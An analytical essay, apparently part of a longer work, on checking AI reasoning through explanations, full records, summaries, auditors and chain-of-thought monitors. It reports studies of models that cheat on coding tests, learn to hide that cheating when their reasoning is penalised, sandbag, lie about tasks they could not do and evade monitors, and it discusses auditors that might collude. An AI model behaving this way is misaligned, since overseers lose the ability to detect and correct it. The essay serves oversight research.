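Greenblatt thinks later cases will be harder than this one. Here the agents reasoned in ordinary language, they were not generally much more capable than people, and the scale was fairly modest. He expects all three advantages to disappear. An oracle worth consulting about new organisms would probably already be much more capable than people, at least in biology.

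### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

Yampolskiy argues that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. If he is right, better formatting and more patient readers will never fully solve the problem.

His main example is a bank's neural network that looks at 100 facts about an applicant and approves or refuses a mortgage. An explanation that includes all 100 facts and all the network's weights is accurate but nearly useless to the applicant. The bank could instead name only the one or two most important facts, which would be easy to follow. But the other facts also contributed to the decision, and without them it might have gone the other way.

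Two facts are sometimes enough to explain a refusal, so the example proves less than it seems to. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system adds up a number for each fact and approves anyone whose total is zero or more. An applicant's debts count for −40 and their missed payments for −25. If the other 98 facts can never add more than 30 in total, the applicant's score can't exceed −35. The explanation "We refused you because of your debts and missed payments, and nothing else could have changed that" is then short, clear and exactly true. But if all 100 facts count for about the same and the total comes to −0.1, no two of them explain the refusal, and an accurate explanation has to describe all 100.

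Yampolskiy supports the general claim with a result about compressing data. A computer can encode an AI's decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a string of zeros and ones. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model while keeping everything relevant, so he treats explaining as a form of compression that loses nothing. There are 2^*N* strings of length *N*, but only

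1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*N*−1) = 2^*N* − 1

shorter strings, including the empty one. That is one too few, so no method can give every string of length *N* a shorter version of its own. The same counting shows that any method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten digits or more.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to strings in general, most of which are random noise, so it doesn't establish how many of an AI's actual decisions are incompressible. Lossless compression is also the wrong standard for an explanation. It would let the applicant reconstruct every weight in the network, when they only want to know why the bank refused them. The short explanation about debts and missed payments gives them all the information they need, even though it leaves out nearly all the information in the model.

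His second argument is that a perfect explanation is a proof that the decision was correct, and proofs can be too long for anyone to check, so explanations can be too. In his example, a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. The length of that proof depends on how many legal replies the opponent has. If there is only one each time, the proof is a single line of play that a beginner can follow. If there are three at each of the 11 moves before the mate, the proof has 3^11, or 177,147, lines.

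Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements about numbers have no proof in a given formal system. If decisions correspond to true statements and explanations to their proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence needn't preserve what the decisions are about, which makes the argument hard to apply. If an oracle recommends a microbe because of 40 simulations, for example, those simulations explain the recommendation even though they don't prove that the microbe is good.

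His argument supports only a claim about some decisions, and the mortgage with 100 equally weighted facts is a believable example. But he concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable, and the forced checkmate in his own paper is a counterexample.

He also considers having the AI choose only decisions that it can explain, but rejects this because the AI would sometimes pass over the best decision, and doing so might itself be unsafe. That could be a serious objection for an emergency treatment. For bacon, the loss is worth accepting, because a microbe that biologists can understand is better than one with a slightly higher yield that they have to take on trust.

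### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have had to decide whether to believe arguments that nobody can read in full. One is the proof that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some cubes need at least 20 moves, then about another 15 years and a computer cluster to prove that 20 are always enough.

A child can check a 20-move solution to one scrambled Rubik's Cube by making the moves. But the cube has about 43 quintillion positions (43 followed by 18 zeros), and checking a solution to each at one per second would take more than a trillion years. People who accept that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer haven't checked them all. They can study the mathematics that reduces the number of cases and the program that handles the rest, and anyone who doubts the result can write a different program and see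 whether it gets the same result.

People can check the method for the cube instead of every position because people wrote the program and can state exactly what it has to establish, which is that every position has a solution of at most 20 moves. They can't check an oracle's record of 100,000 designs this way, because nobody wrote the procedure by which a language model comes up with microbes. "This microbe does nothing we would object to" is also too imprecise a statement, so it is unclear what a proof of it would contain. For the parts of a design that people can state precisely, a computer might check the proof.

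### Searching the record for one thing

One reply is that nobody needs to read the full record, just as people can use a telephone directory without reading all of it.

In the bacon case, the most useful thing to look up is probably a safer design that the oracle rejected. Suppose a biologist searches the 100,000 entries for microbes that can't survive outside the factory and finds 40. According to the record, the oracle rejected the best of these because it would yield 2% less bacon. The biologist has learned this in a few minutes, might never have learned it from the rationale, and can now ask for the safer microbe instead.

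The Hugging Face investigation shows how well a narrow search can work. Wijk and colleagues wanted to know whether any agent had thought of alerting a human to what was going on. An AI reader searched all the transcripts and found ten possible cases. Between three and six were real, and none of those agents went through with it. The search gave three people a fairly clear answer from a record that would have taken them years to read.

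The investigators' search for falsified outputs went less smoothly. An early search for deception, on a small sample of transcripts, missed the falsification. Once they knew about it, they could search for it specifically, which is much easier, and they found the 96 cases. Even this search missed some, including one by the agent that had set up the message board.

Finding a danger in the record therefore means much more than failing to find one. Suppose that one design in ten has a hidden danger, that the record mentions the danger in half of those cases, and that a search catches 80% of the mentions and never raises a false alarm. The search then catches 40% of the dangerous designs. When it finds nothing, the chance that the design is dangerous is

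(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9) ≈ 6%

compared with 10% before the search. A perfect search would only bring it down to about 5%, because half of the dangers aren't in the record at all.

People could improve on this by deciding in advance what the record must contain. If the oracle has to test every design for survival in soil, fresh water and the human gut, and separate software logs the results, a search can also find designs with missing tests. This applies the form with fixed questions to 100,000 designs instead of one. The required tests make the record longer, but that matters little to someone who is only searching it.

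## The written reasoning of today's models and what monitors find in it

A language model's chain of thought is the closest thing to a full record of its reasoning that people can read. There is usually too much of it for people to check, so developers have other models read it and flag misbehaviour.

Even a perfect monitor can find only what the model wrote. If the network's unwritten computation favoured hardy microbes, or passed over a safer design, the chain of thought might show no sign of either.

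A chain of thought may still reveal more than a rationale, because developers who train reasoning models often reward only the final answer. The model then gains little by making its reasoning look good, but benefits from writing down whatever helps it reach the answer. That text is usually in ordinary language because the model learned from human writing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares this unscored reasoning to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes.

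### Catching a model that cheats

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), used a monitor while training what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. In each programming task, the model had to add a feature so that a program passed a set of automatic tests. It learned two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the run before all the tests had taken place, and the other made the testing software skip them.

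The monitor was GPT-4o, which was weaker at programming than the model it checked. One version of the monitor was given only the model's actions and outputs, while the other was also given the model's chain of thought.

| What the monitor saw | Early endings caught | Skipped tests caught | Both tricks together | Flags that matched a known trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
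| The same, plus the chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor missed 5% of this cheating with the chain of thought and 40% without it. Both versions were probably more accurate than the last column suggests, because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating and some of its other flags may have been right.

In one task, the model wrote that a proper solution would be "Hard" and that it could "fudge" the result by making a checking function always report success. To catch this from the code alone, the monitor would have to work out what the function should have done. The chain of thought contained the plan in plain words, which helps explain how a weaker model can check a stronger one.

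The 95% covers only two tricks that the researchers already knew and could find with a text search. They had come across few other tricks that the monitor missed, but they hadn't looked systematically. The monitor also checked for a decision to cheat, and an oracle that merely overlooks a danger makes no such decision.

Developers also have to run the monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's view that its chain-of-thought monitoring, which wasn't running at the time, would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

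### Training against the monitor

If a monitor can spot cheating, developers may want to penalise the model during training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They told it not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once they undid the edits.

Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on and wrote openly about it in its chain of thought. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case. With the penalty, the model cheated less and produced more genuine solutions. But it still cheated fairly often, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero because the model had learned to cheat without writing about it.

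Something similar happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval. In both cases, the reward depended on what a reader thought of the text, and the text became less useful for finding faults. The cheating in this experiment was simple, and a monitor that also saw the model's actions could have caught much of it. Models might find more complicated cheating harder to carry out without reasoning about it in writing, though Baker and colleagues expect them to get better at this.

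The researchers also tried using the monitor only as a filter. The unpenalised model made up to 32 attempts at a task, and the researchers took the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model did better than the filtered one. About a quarter of the way through, however, the penalised model's cheating solutions began to get past the monitor much more often, while the filtered model's rate stayed low. But by the middle of training, the unpenalised model often made 32 attempts without producing a solution that the monitor accepted.

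Baker and colleagues could tell when a penalised model started hiding things only because they had another way to detect cheating. For most tasks, developers have no such method, so they wouldn't know when to stop penalising the model. The researchers therefore suggest leaving the chain of thought alone and accepting a somewhat less capable or more expensive model. They call this tradeoff a "monitorability tax".

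Less direct pressure might have the same effect. Developers may penalise long chains of thought to save money, or train on users' preferences after showing them summaries of the reasoning. Even fixing the faults a monitor finds could favour the kinds of cheating it misses, although Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this.

### How to measure monitorability

To find out whether chains of thought are becoming less revealing, researchers need a measure that works for different models and different kinds of behaviour. OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments in December 2025, which Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), describe in detail. In each one, the researchers know something about the model's behaviour and test whether a monitor can work it out. They use three types of evaluation:

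- An intervention evaluation works like the hint tests, often with more natural changes to the input. For example, the researchers add a patient's own guess to a list of symptoms. If the model now gives that diagnosis more often, the monitor should find signs that the guess influenced it.
- A process evaluation uses problems that have only a few possible solutions. In one, a muon, a short-lived particle, travels 1,000 metres in two millionths of a second by its own clock, and the model has to find its speed. Simple division gives a speed faster than light, so a correct solution needs relativity. Experts listed three ways to solve it, and the monitor should find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
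- In an outcome-property evaluation, the result itself reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect it.

The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor flags with the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of dangerous designs and clears 90% of safe ones has a g-mean² of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags half of everything at random scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because if one design in 100 is dangerous, a monitor that clears every design is 99% accurate but has a g-mean² of zero. The score also doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so developers can use it to compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

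The same formula can be applied to people. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw the chain of thought rejected 46% of wrong answers and accepted 75% of right ones, which gives 0.46 × 0.75 ≈ 0.35.

Intervention evaluations need a different formula, because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose that a model gives the patient's diagnosis 25% of the time when it hasn't seen the patient's guess, and 85% of the time when it has. The guess accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, so the smallest share of matching answers that it could have caused is

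*R* = (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 0.71

Let *z* be the share of matching answers that the monitor attributes to the guess. The score is

g-mean² = min(1, *z* / *R*) × √(*n*₁ × *n*₀)

where *n*₁ is the share of non-matching answers that the monitor correctly leaves alone when the guess is present, and *n*₀ is the share of all answers that it leaves alone when the guess is absent. Multiplying them stops a monitor from getting a good score by doing well in only one of the two situations.

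This version can overstate how well a monitor detects the guess's influence. Suppose the model followed the guess 80% of the time and otherwise picked one of four diagnoses at random. The guess would then have caused 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of the matching answers. A monitor that flagged only 71% of the matching answers would miss at least 24% of those the guess caused, yet still get a perfect detection score.

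*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same g-mean² but treats monitorability as a property of the model alone. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, since a better monitor would get a higher score from the same text.

### What affects the score

Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Thinking was a much better monitor when it saw only a model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and final answers. This held in nearly every setting they studied. Access to everything was generally best, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

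One comparison covered four OpenAI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. The OpenAI models tended to score higher, and Claude scored lowest. But every monitor was an OpenAI model, and the writing of related models may have been easier for it to interpret. The comparison also left out newer Claude and Gemini models, whose developers released only summaries of their reasoning.

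Some behaviour was hard to detect even with the chain of thought. In one set of tasks, the researchers removed something essential, such as the picture a question asked about, and some models claimed to have done the task anyway. Such a lie takes little planning, and in some real cases the chain of thought showed no sign of it. OpenAI also reports very low detection scores on a test of whether models flatter users who ask if they behaved badly in a personal dispute. For the other kinds of misbehaviour in the outcome-property tests, Guan and colleagues attributed the misses they found to labelling errors.

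More reinforcement learning did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, scores rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a marked dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. The scores largely followed the length of the chains of thought. Two runs are little evidence, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability. When the researchers deliberately trained a model to make its reasoning uninformative, its scores fell sharply.

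One apparent fall in a monitor's score during training turned out to be a measurement error. The monitor was being tested on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that they had sampled 30 answers to each question with a reason to sandbag and 30 without one, then kept every question where the reason seemed to have an effect. Even if the reason has no effect, it will seem to have one on about half of the questions by chance, and the monitor loses marks for missing sandbagging that never happened. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to choose the questions and the other 40% to calculate the score. After this correction, too few questions were left in the later part of the run to report a score.

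A model's size also affects how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI trained a series of models, using about 100 times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest, and let each reason for different lengths of time. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. It also used more computation to run, which is another form of the monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

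Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought rather than the model's reply. Someone who asks the oracle whether its microbe survives in rivers may therefore learn more from its reasoning than from its reply.

Guan and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can be perfectly monitorable without being complete. A model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows this can still follow the working. This is a good defence of leaving out what the monitor already knows, but not of leaving out facts about a new microbe that only the oracle has worked out.

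### Reasoning that the model has to write down

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person multiplies two large numbers on paper. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues used this to argue that monitoring should work where it matters most. Earlier failures, including those in the hint tests, came from questions that models could answer without a chain of thought, so the text could be a justification added to a finished answer. If a model needs the chain of thought to solve the problem, they argued, a monitor can find the reasoning there.

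Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) accepted the distinction in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, but found failures in the supposedly safe cases. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, patient records with 22 facts and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately. They then deleted one fact from a record and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with and without that fact.

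The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and a note headed "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. It often copied out the patient's details at the start, so the researchers counted a fact as a reason only if the model used it in its reasoning. Another model did the counting and agreed with human labels about 95% of the time.

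A model may need to write down its reasoning about laboratory values but be able to account for the patient's sex at the last moment, without writing anything about it. To test this, the researchers took chains of thought written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the note. Most of the influence must have come earlier, by changing what the model wrote, even though it didn't write about the fact itself.

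The patient's sex is relevant to thyroid disease, so using it was not misbehaviour. The models were small, with 31 billion weights at most. A model would also get a perfect score on this test if it listed every fact as one it relied on. But the result shows that a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer without revealing what influenced that answer.

Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a model must spend many consecutive steps mainly on what the monitor is looking for. In the bacon case, an oracle that needed a long calculation to make its microbe survive in rivers would probably write that calculation down, but a slight preference for hardy microbes that affected each choice a little might never appear in its written reasoning.

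The necessary steps can also be wrong even when the answer is right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the models saw only correct working. On new problems of that length, correct answers nearly always came with valid working. On problems with 23 operations, the model got 58% right, and 31.6% of those correct answers had invalid working. In more than half of these invalid cases, the arithmetic was correct but the model had used the wrong quantities.

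Some of those errors may be harmless. In one example from the paper, the problem states that two quantities are equal. The checker would reject a solution that substituted one for the other, though most readers would accept it. The checker's strictness does not explain another result as easily. When the researchers shuffled the words in 10% of the sentences in the training examples, the model did as well as before, answering 60% of the hardest problems correctly, but none of its working passed the checks. Text can evidently help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it.

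A few invalid steps may not stop a monitor from spotting a plan to cheat, but they are a problem for a biologist who wants to check why a microbe is safe. The errors became more common on problems harder than those in training, which are the sort people would most want to give an oracle. Puduppully and colleagues note that invalid working doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. Their models were also thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

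### A decline in the newest models

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in its chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. According to the company's report, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) adds that Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol even when the monitor saw everything, and that this was true at most output lengths. Shorter chains of thought therefore probably don't fully explain the decrease.

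OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Its tests also suggest Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model that misbehaves less often but reveals less when it does could be safer overall, but that would be harder to confirm.

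Astra can also complete many more tasks without any chain of thought, according to Davies and Bearman. If Emmons and colleagues are right, that should worry anyone who relies on monitoring, because a model that doesn't need to write down its reasoning may not do so. Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it says the chain of thought is still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

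The companies made these assessments themselves, and their methods differ too much for a ranking. Still, developers have little reason to exaggerate a fault in their own products. The fairly reassuring results of December 2025 came from older models and no longer describe the most capable ones.

### Reasoning without text

Astra's design may be part of the reason for its decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes reports that Astra is a "looped transformer", a network that passes its calculations through the same layers several times, which lets it do more work before it writes each token. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the reports.

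Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They said other companies might take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

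Some experimental models already do their intermediate reasoning without words. An ordinary model chooses a token at each step and reads it back, while a latent-reasoning model feeds its internal numbers straight into the next step without choosing a token. This takes less computation, because a few steps can replace a long text.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared text and latent reasoning in small models with about a billion weights. On school-level mathematics, the model that reasoned in text solved 61.9% of problems, two latent models solved about 56%, and a model that answered at once solved 25.5%. The latent models kept most of the benefit of reasoning but produced no written reasoning to read.

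The researchers then trained all the models to rely on answers suggested by the user, and tested which monitors could detect this. The most consistent monitor was a probe that read the model's activations as it answered, which worked for latent reasoning as well as for text. A monitor that read the text could match the probe in mathematics, where the written working might lead to a different number from the model's answer. The text monitor did worse on common-sense questions, because many different arguments can support the same answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in text.

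That is encouraging, but a probe needs training on labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. The researchers could make thousands by adding suggested answers to questions, but nobody has thousands of examples of an oracle leaving out its own prediction that its microbe will thrive in rivers. Someone reading text can also notice a danger they weren't looking for, whereas this probe detects only the behaviour it was trained on.

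### The case for publishing the measurements

When OpenAI released most of its evaluation data in April 2026, it promised to include monitorability results in the reports on its future reasoning models. Davies and Bearman want every leading developer to publish such results. Without them, monitorability could decline gradually, and outsiders might learn of it only after a monitor had missed something serious. Publication would also make it easier for a company to accept the monitorability tax, since it could see whether its competitors were doing the same.

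They propose five things for companies to disclose, chosen from 21 candidates:

- access for approved outsiders to the raw chains of thought and relevant details of the model's design
- a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- results from several kinds of faithfulness test
- the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone

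The last of these guards against crediting the chain of thought for detections that could be made without it. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed, but so did a simple rule based only on the final answers.

Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five, though at least one company had reported each of the five. Companies have reasons to withhold the first, raw chains of thought. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The proposal therefore limits access to approved evaluators, governments and researchers. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR under agreed terms.

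Without that access, outsiders would have to trust each company's own figures. A company that publishes its figures also isn't obliged to act on them. OpenAI, for example, disclosed Astra's lower monitorability and still released the model.

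## Summaries of the record and independent auditors

The oracle's rationale is short enough to read but can leave out the rivers. The full record may mention them, but it is 100,000 pages long. One compromise is a ten-page summary of the record, which could explain how the oracle searched, which designs came close and why it rejected them. A biologist could read the summary over lunch, but she would learn about the rivers only if the person or program summarizing the record included them.

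### What a summary has to leave out

A summary of *n* bits (zeros and ones) can distinguish at most 2^*n* records, so if there are more possible records, some must share a summary. A page of text takes about 24,000 bits, and a record of 100,000 pages takes about 2.4 billion. On average, each possible one-page summary would have to stand for 2^(2,400,000,000 − 24,000) records.

Nearly all of those records would be gibberish, which was also the weakness of Yampolskiy's argument about compression. But sensible records can share a summary too. For example, two records might differ in a single entry. In one, design C dies within an hour in river water, and in the other it is still multiplying after a month. The same summary is true of both: "The oracle considered 100,000 designs, rejected most of them for poor yield, and chose C for its fat content."

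The shortness of the summary isn't really the obstacle. One bit is enough to separate every harmless record from every dangerous one, if it is 1 for the dangerous ones and 0 for the rest. Let *D*(*r*) be 1 if record *r* reveals a danger and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S*(*r*) be its summary. A harmless record never shares a summary with a dangerous one only if there is some rule *g* with

*D*(*r*) = *g*(*S*(*r*)) for every record *r*

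so that a reader who knew the rule could tell from the summary alone whether the record contained a danger. The summariser doesn't have to apply the rule. It could copy out every entry about survival outside the factory and let the biologist judge them, but it would have to know that those are the entries to copy.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) shows how well a selection works when the people making it know which facts matter. Researchers replaced a model's chain of thought with other texts and measured how often the model then got the right answer. One replacement, no longer than the original, listed the sentences that contained the necessary facts. With this list, accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the full chain of thought on one set of questions and was 2.2 to 2.7 points higher on another. The researchers could build the list because they already knew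 which sentences supported the right answer. Nobody can build such a list for the microbe without already knowing what is wrong with it.

The last line of the chain of thought also did nearly as well as the whole chain, coming within 2 points of it. Judging summaries by whether they lead to the same answer is therefore risky, since a summary that kept only the conclusion would pass.

Researchers can also measure how much each step affects the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), they cut off a chain of thought after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. If 15 of the 50 continuations reached that answer when the chain was cut just before a step, and 40 did when it was cut just after, the step was important. A summariser could keep the steps with the largest jumps in this count, but the count only measures importance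 to the answer. If the oracle noted that C thrives in rivers and carried on because nobody had asked about rivers, the note would not affect its choice, so the summary would drop it. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* lists choosing the sentences for a reasoning summary among nine hard problems for researchers.

In the 2012 debate over Karnofsky's tool AI, one commenter objected that turning raw calculations into a readable account of a plan's consequences would itself take a lot of intelligence. The commenter added that the summarising program wouldn't be a safe tool either, because its summaries presumably wouldn't come with alternatives or an explanation of how it had produced them. Language models can now summarise technical text easily, so the remaining difficulty is trusting the summariser. Someone who asks for a record of how it made its choices gets a second long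 document to check.

### The summaries that companies show

Many people who use reasoning models already get summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI does not show users the raw chain of thought of its reasoning models, and when its researchers compared models from several companies in 2025, the newer ones from Google and Anthropic came only with summaries. A language model writes these summaries, and OpenAI called those for o1, its first reasoning model, "model-generated". In the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, a user of Anthropic's Claude thought the text on the screen was the complete chain of thought until a commenter replied that Anthropic uses a summariser model. Anthropic's earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, explained when it summarised, but according to the thread, the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 lack this wording.

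Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the reasons OpenAI gave, when it released o1, for withholding the full chain of thought. The company might want to monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating the user. This would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users. It also didn't want users to see a chain of thought without that training. Its other reasons included user experience and competitive advantage.

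The argument about monitoring fits what Baker and colleagues later found when they penalised a model for incriminating thoughts. But it is directly a reason only against training the chain of thought, which a company could leave untrained and still publish. It bears on publication because published reasoning would produce embarrassing quotations, which would put pressure on the company to tidy the text up.

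Companies also have a competitive reason to hide a model's reasoning. A rival can train a cheaper model to imitate the reasoning of an expensive one, and *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that hiding the reasoning makes this harder. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying its models in this way. DeepSeek showed everyone the whole chain of thought of its own model, R1. Users liked this, which put pressure on Western companies to show more of their models' reasoning.

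Sometimes a model returns no summary of its reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three versions of the instructions. The models used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens on hidden reasoning, which the researchers paid for. The summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the instructions. The researchers didn't assess the summaries they did get, because they thought a compressed and possibly unfaithful summary wasn't reliable enough to score.

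Li and colleagues write that a model's raw reasoning contains hesitations, abandoned approaches and corrections, which help a monitor judge how sure the model was. They say a company's summary may remove these, make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. They didn't test this, but it would explain why a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues found that readers who got a summary trusted the AI more but solved problems no better.

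*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Algaba and colleagues (2026) that measured how much the full chain of thought and a summary of it each help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit of both varied substantially with how capable the reader was and whether it could see the original question.

How much a summary appears to help can depend on whether the reader sees the questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 20% right. A reader who sees the questions can predict "right" for the easy ones and "wrong" for the hard ones, and be correct 87.5% of the time without reading any reasoning. A reader who can't see them does best by always predicting "right", and is correct 57.5% of the time. A summary that only revealed how hard the question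 was would help the second reader a lot and the first hardly at all. Yeadon and colleagues raise this problem about comparisons across different questions. An experiment can therefore make summaries look valuable without showing that they help anyone find a mistake.

### What European law requires

European judges have faced a similar choice between too little explanation and too much. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions, and the customer went to court to get it.

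In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach a result, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court accepted neither a bare mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step as an adequate explanation. It suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

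This is close to the short explanation that satisfied the mortgage applicant, who learned that the refusal was due to debts and missed payments. It works there because the person the law protects wants to contest a decision about themselves and knows their own debts. The biologist has a different problem, because she could learn exactly how much less fat would have moved design C out of first place and still know nothing about rivers.

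The judgment also requires companies that refuse to explain because of trade secrets to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. An independent person then examines material that the customer can't, which is roughly the role the 2012 proposal gave to a program.

The EU's AI Act provides for both a record and an explanation. Article 12 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems that automatically log events throughout their lifetime. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 86 gives people affected seriously by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This article is outside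 the chapter that the amendment postponed, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But it covers only high-risk systems, which are defined in the postponed chapter, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

### The auditor and its dilemma

An auditor proposed in 2012 would be a separate process that could summarise the AI's reasoning, and answer questions about it, at any level of detail. The AI would log all its reasoning as a basic part of its design. The AI would not control the auditor, and gaining control of it would count as an escape. The proposer thought the auditor might not need to be very intelligent.

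Being able to ask questions is better than having only a fixed summary. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million groups of records, and the biologist can choose each question based on the earlier answers. If the summary doesn't mention rivers, she can ask about them, but she has to think of them herself unless the auditor brings them up.

The commenter with the bacon example replied that an unintelligent auditor could be fooled. The oracle might follow a long chain of reasoning that looked like a legitimate search for good bacon but led to bacon that takes over the world, and the auditor would answer every question about it to the reader's satisfaction. The commenter added that an auditor intelligent enough to detect this might be "acausally cooperating" with the oracle. In acausal cooperation, two systems cooperate without exchanging messages because each works out how the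 other reasons and expects it to do its part. The auditor might approve the microbe because it predicts that the oracle would cover for it if their roles were reversed.

The worry about a strong auditor rests on more assumptions than the worry about a weak one. The auditor must want something that it could get by misleading people, and it must believe that the oracle's choices correlate with its own. An auditor can be intelligent without meeting either condition, and one that only wants to report correctly has nothing to gain from colluding with the oracle. Still, if a company trains both systems on the same data with the same methods, and one of them develops aims of its own, the other may well share them.

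The Hugging Face investigation offers a little evidence on this. Hundreds of agents cooperated without anyone telling them to, and although a few considered alerting a human, none did. But they cooperated by sending messages, which is much easier than cooperating by predicting one another's behavior, and nobody had asked any of them to audit the others.

To fool a weak auditor, an oracle has to control what its record contains. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that the company's models are bad at this and treats the limitation as reassuring. That reassurance depends on the limitation lasting. OpenAI has since reported that Astra's chain of thought reveals less when the model misbehaves. Training can also make a chain of thought less revealing without the model deliberately controlling anything.

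### How often AI monitors miss misbehaviour

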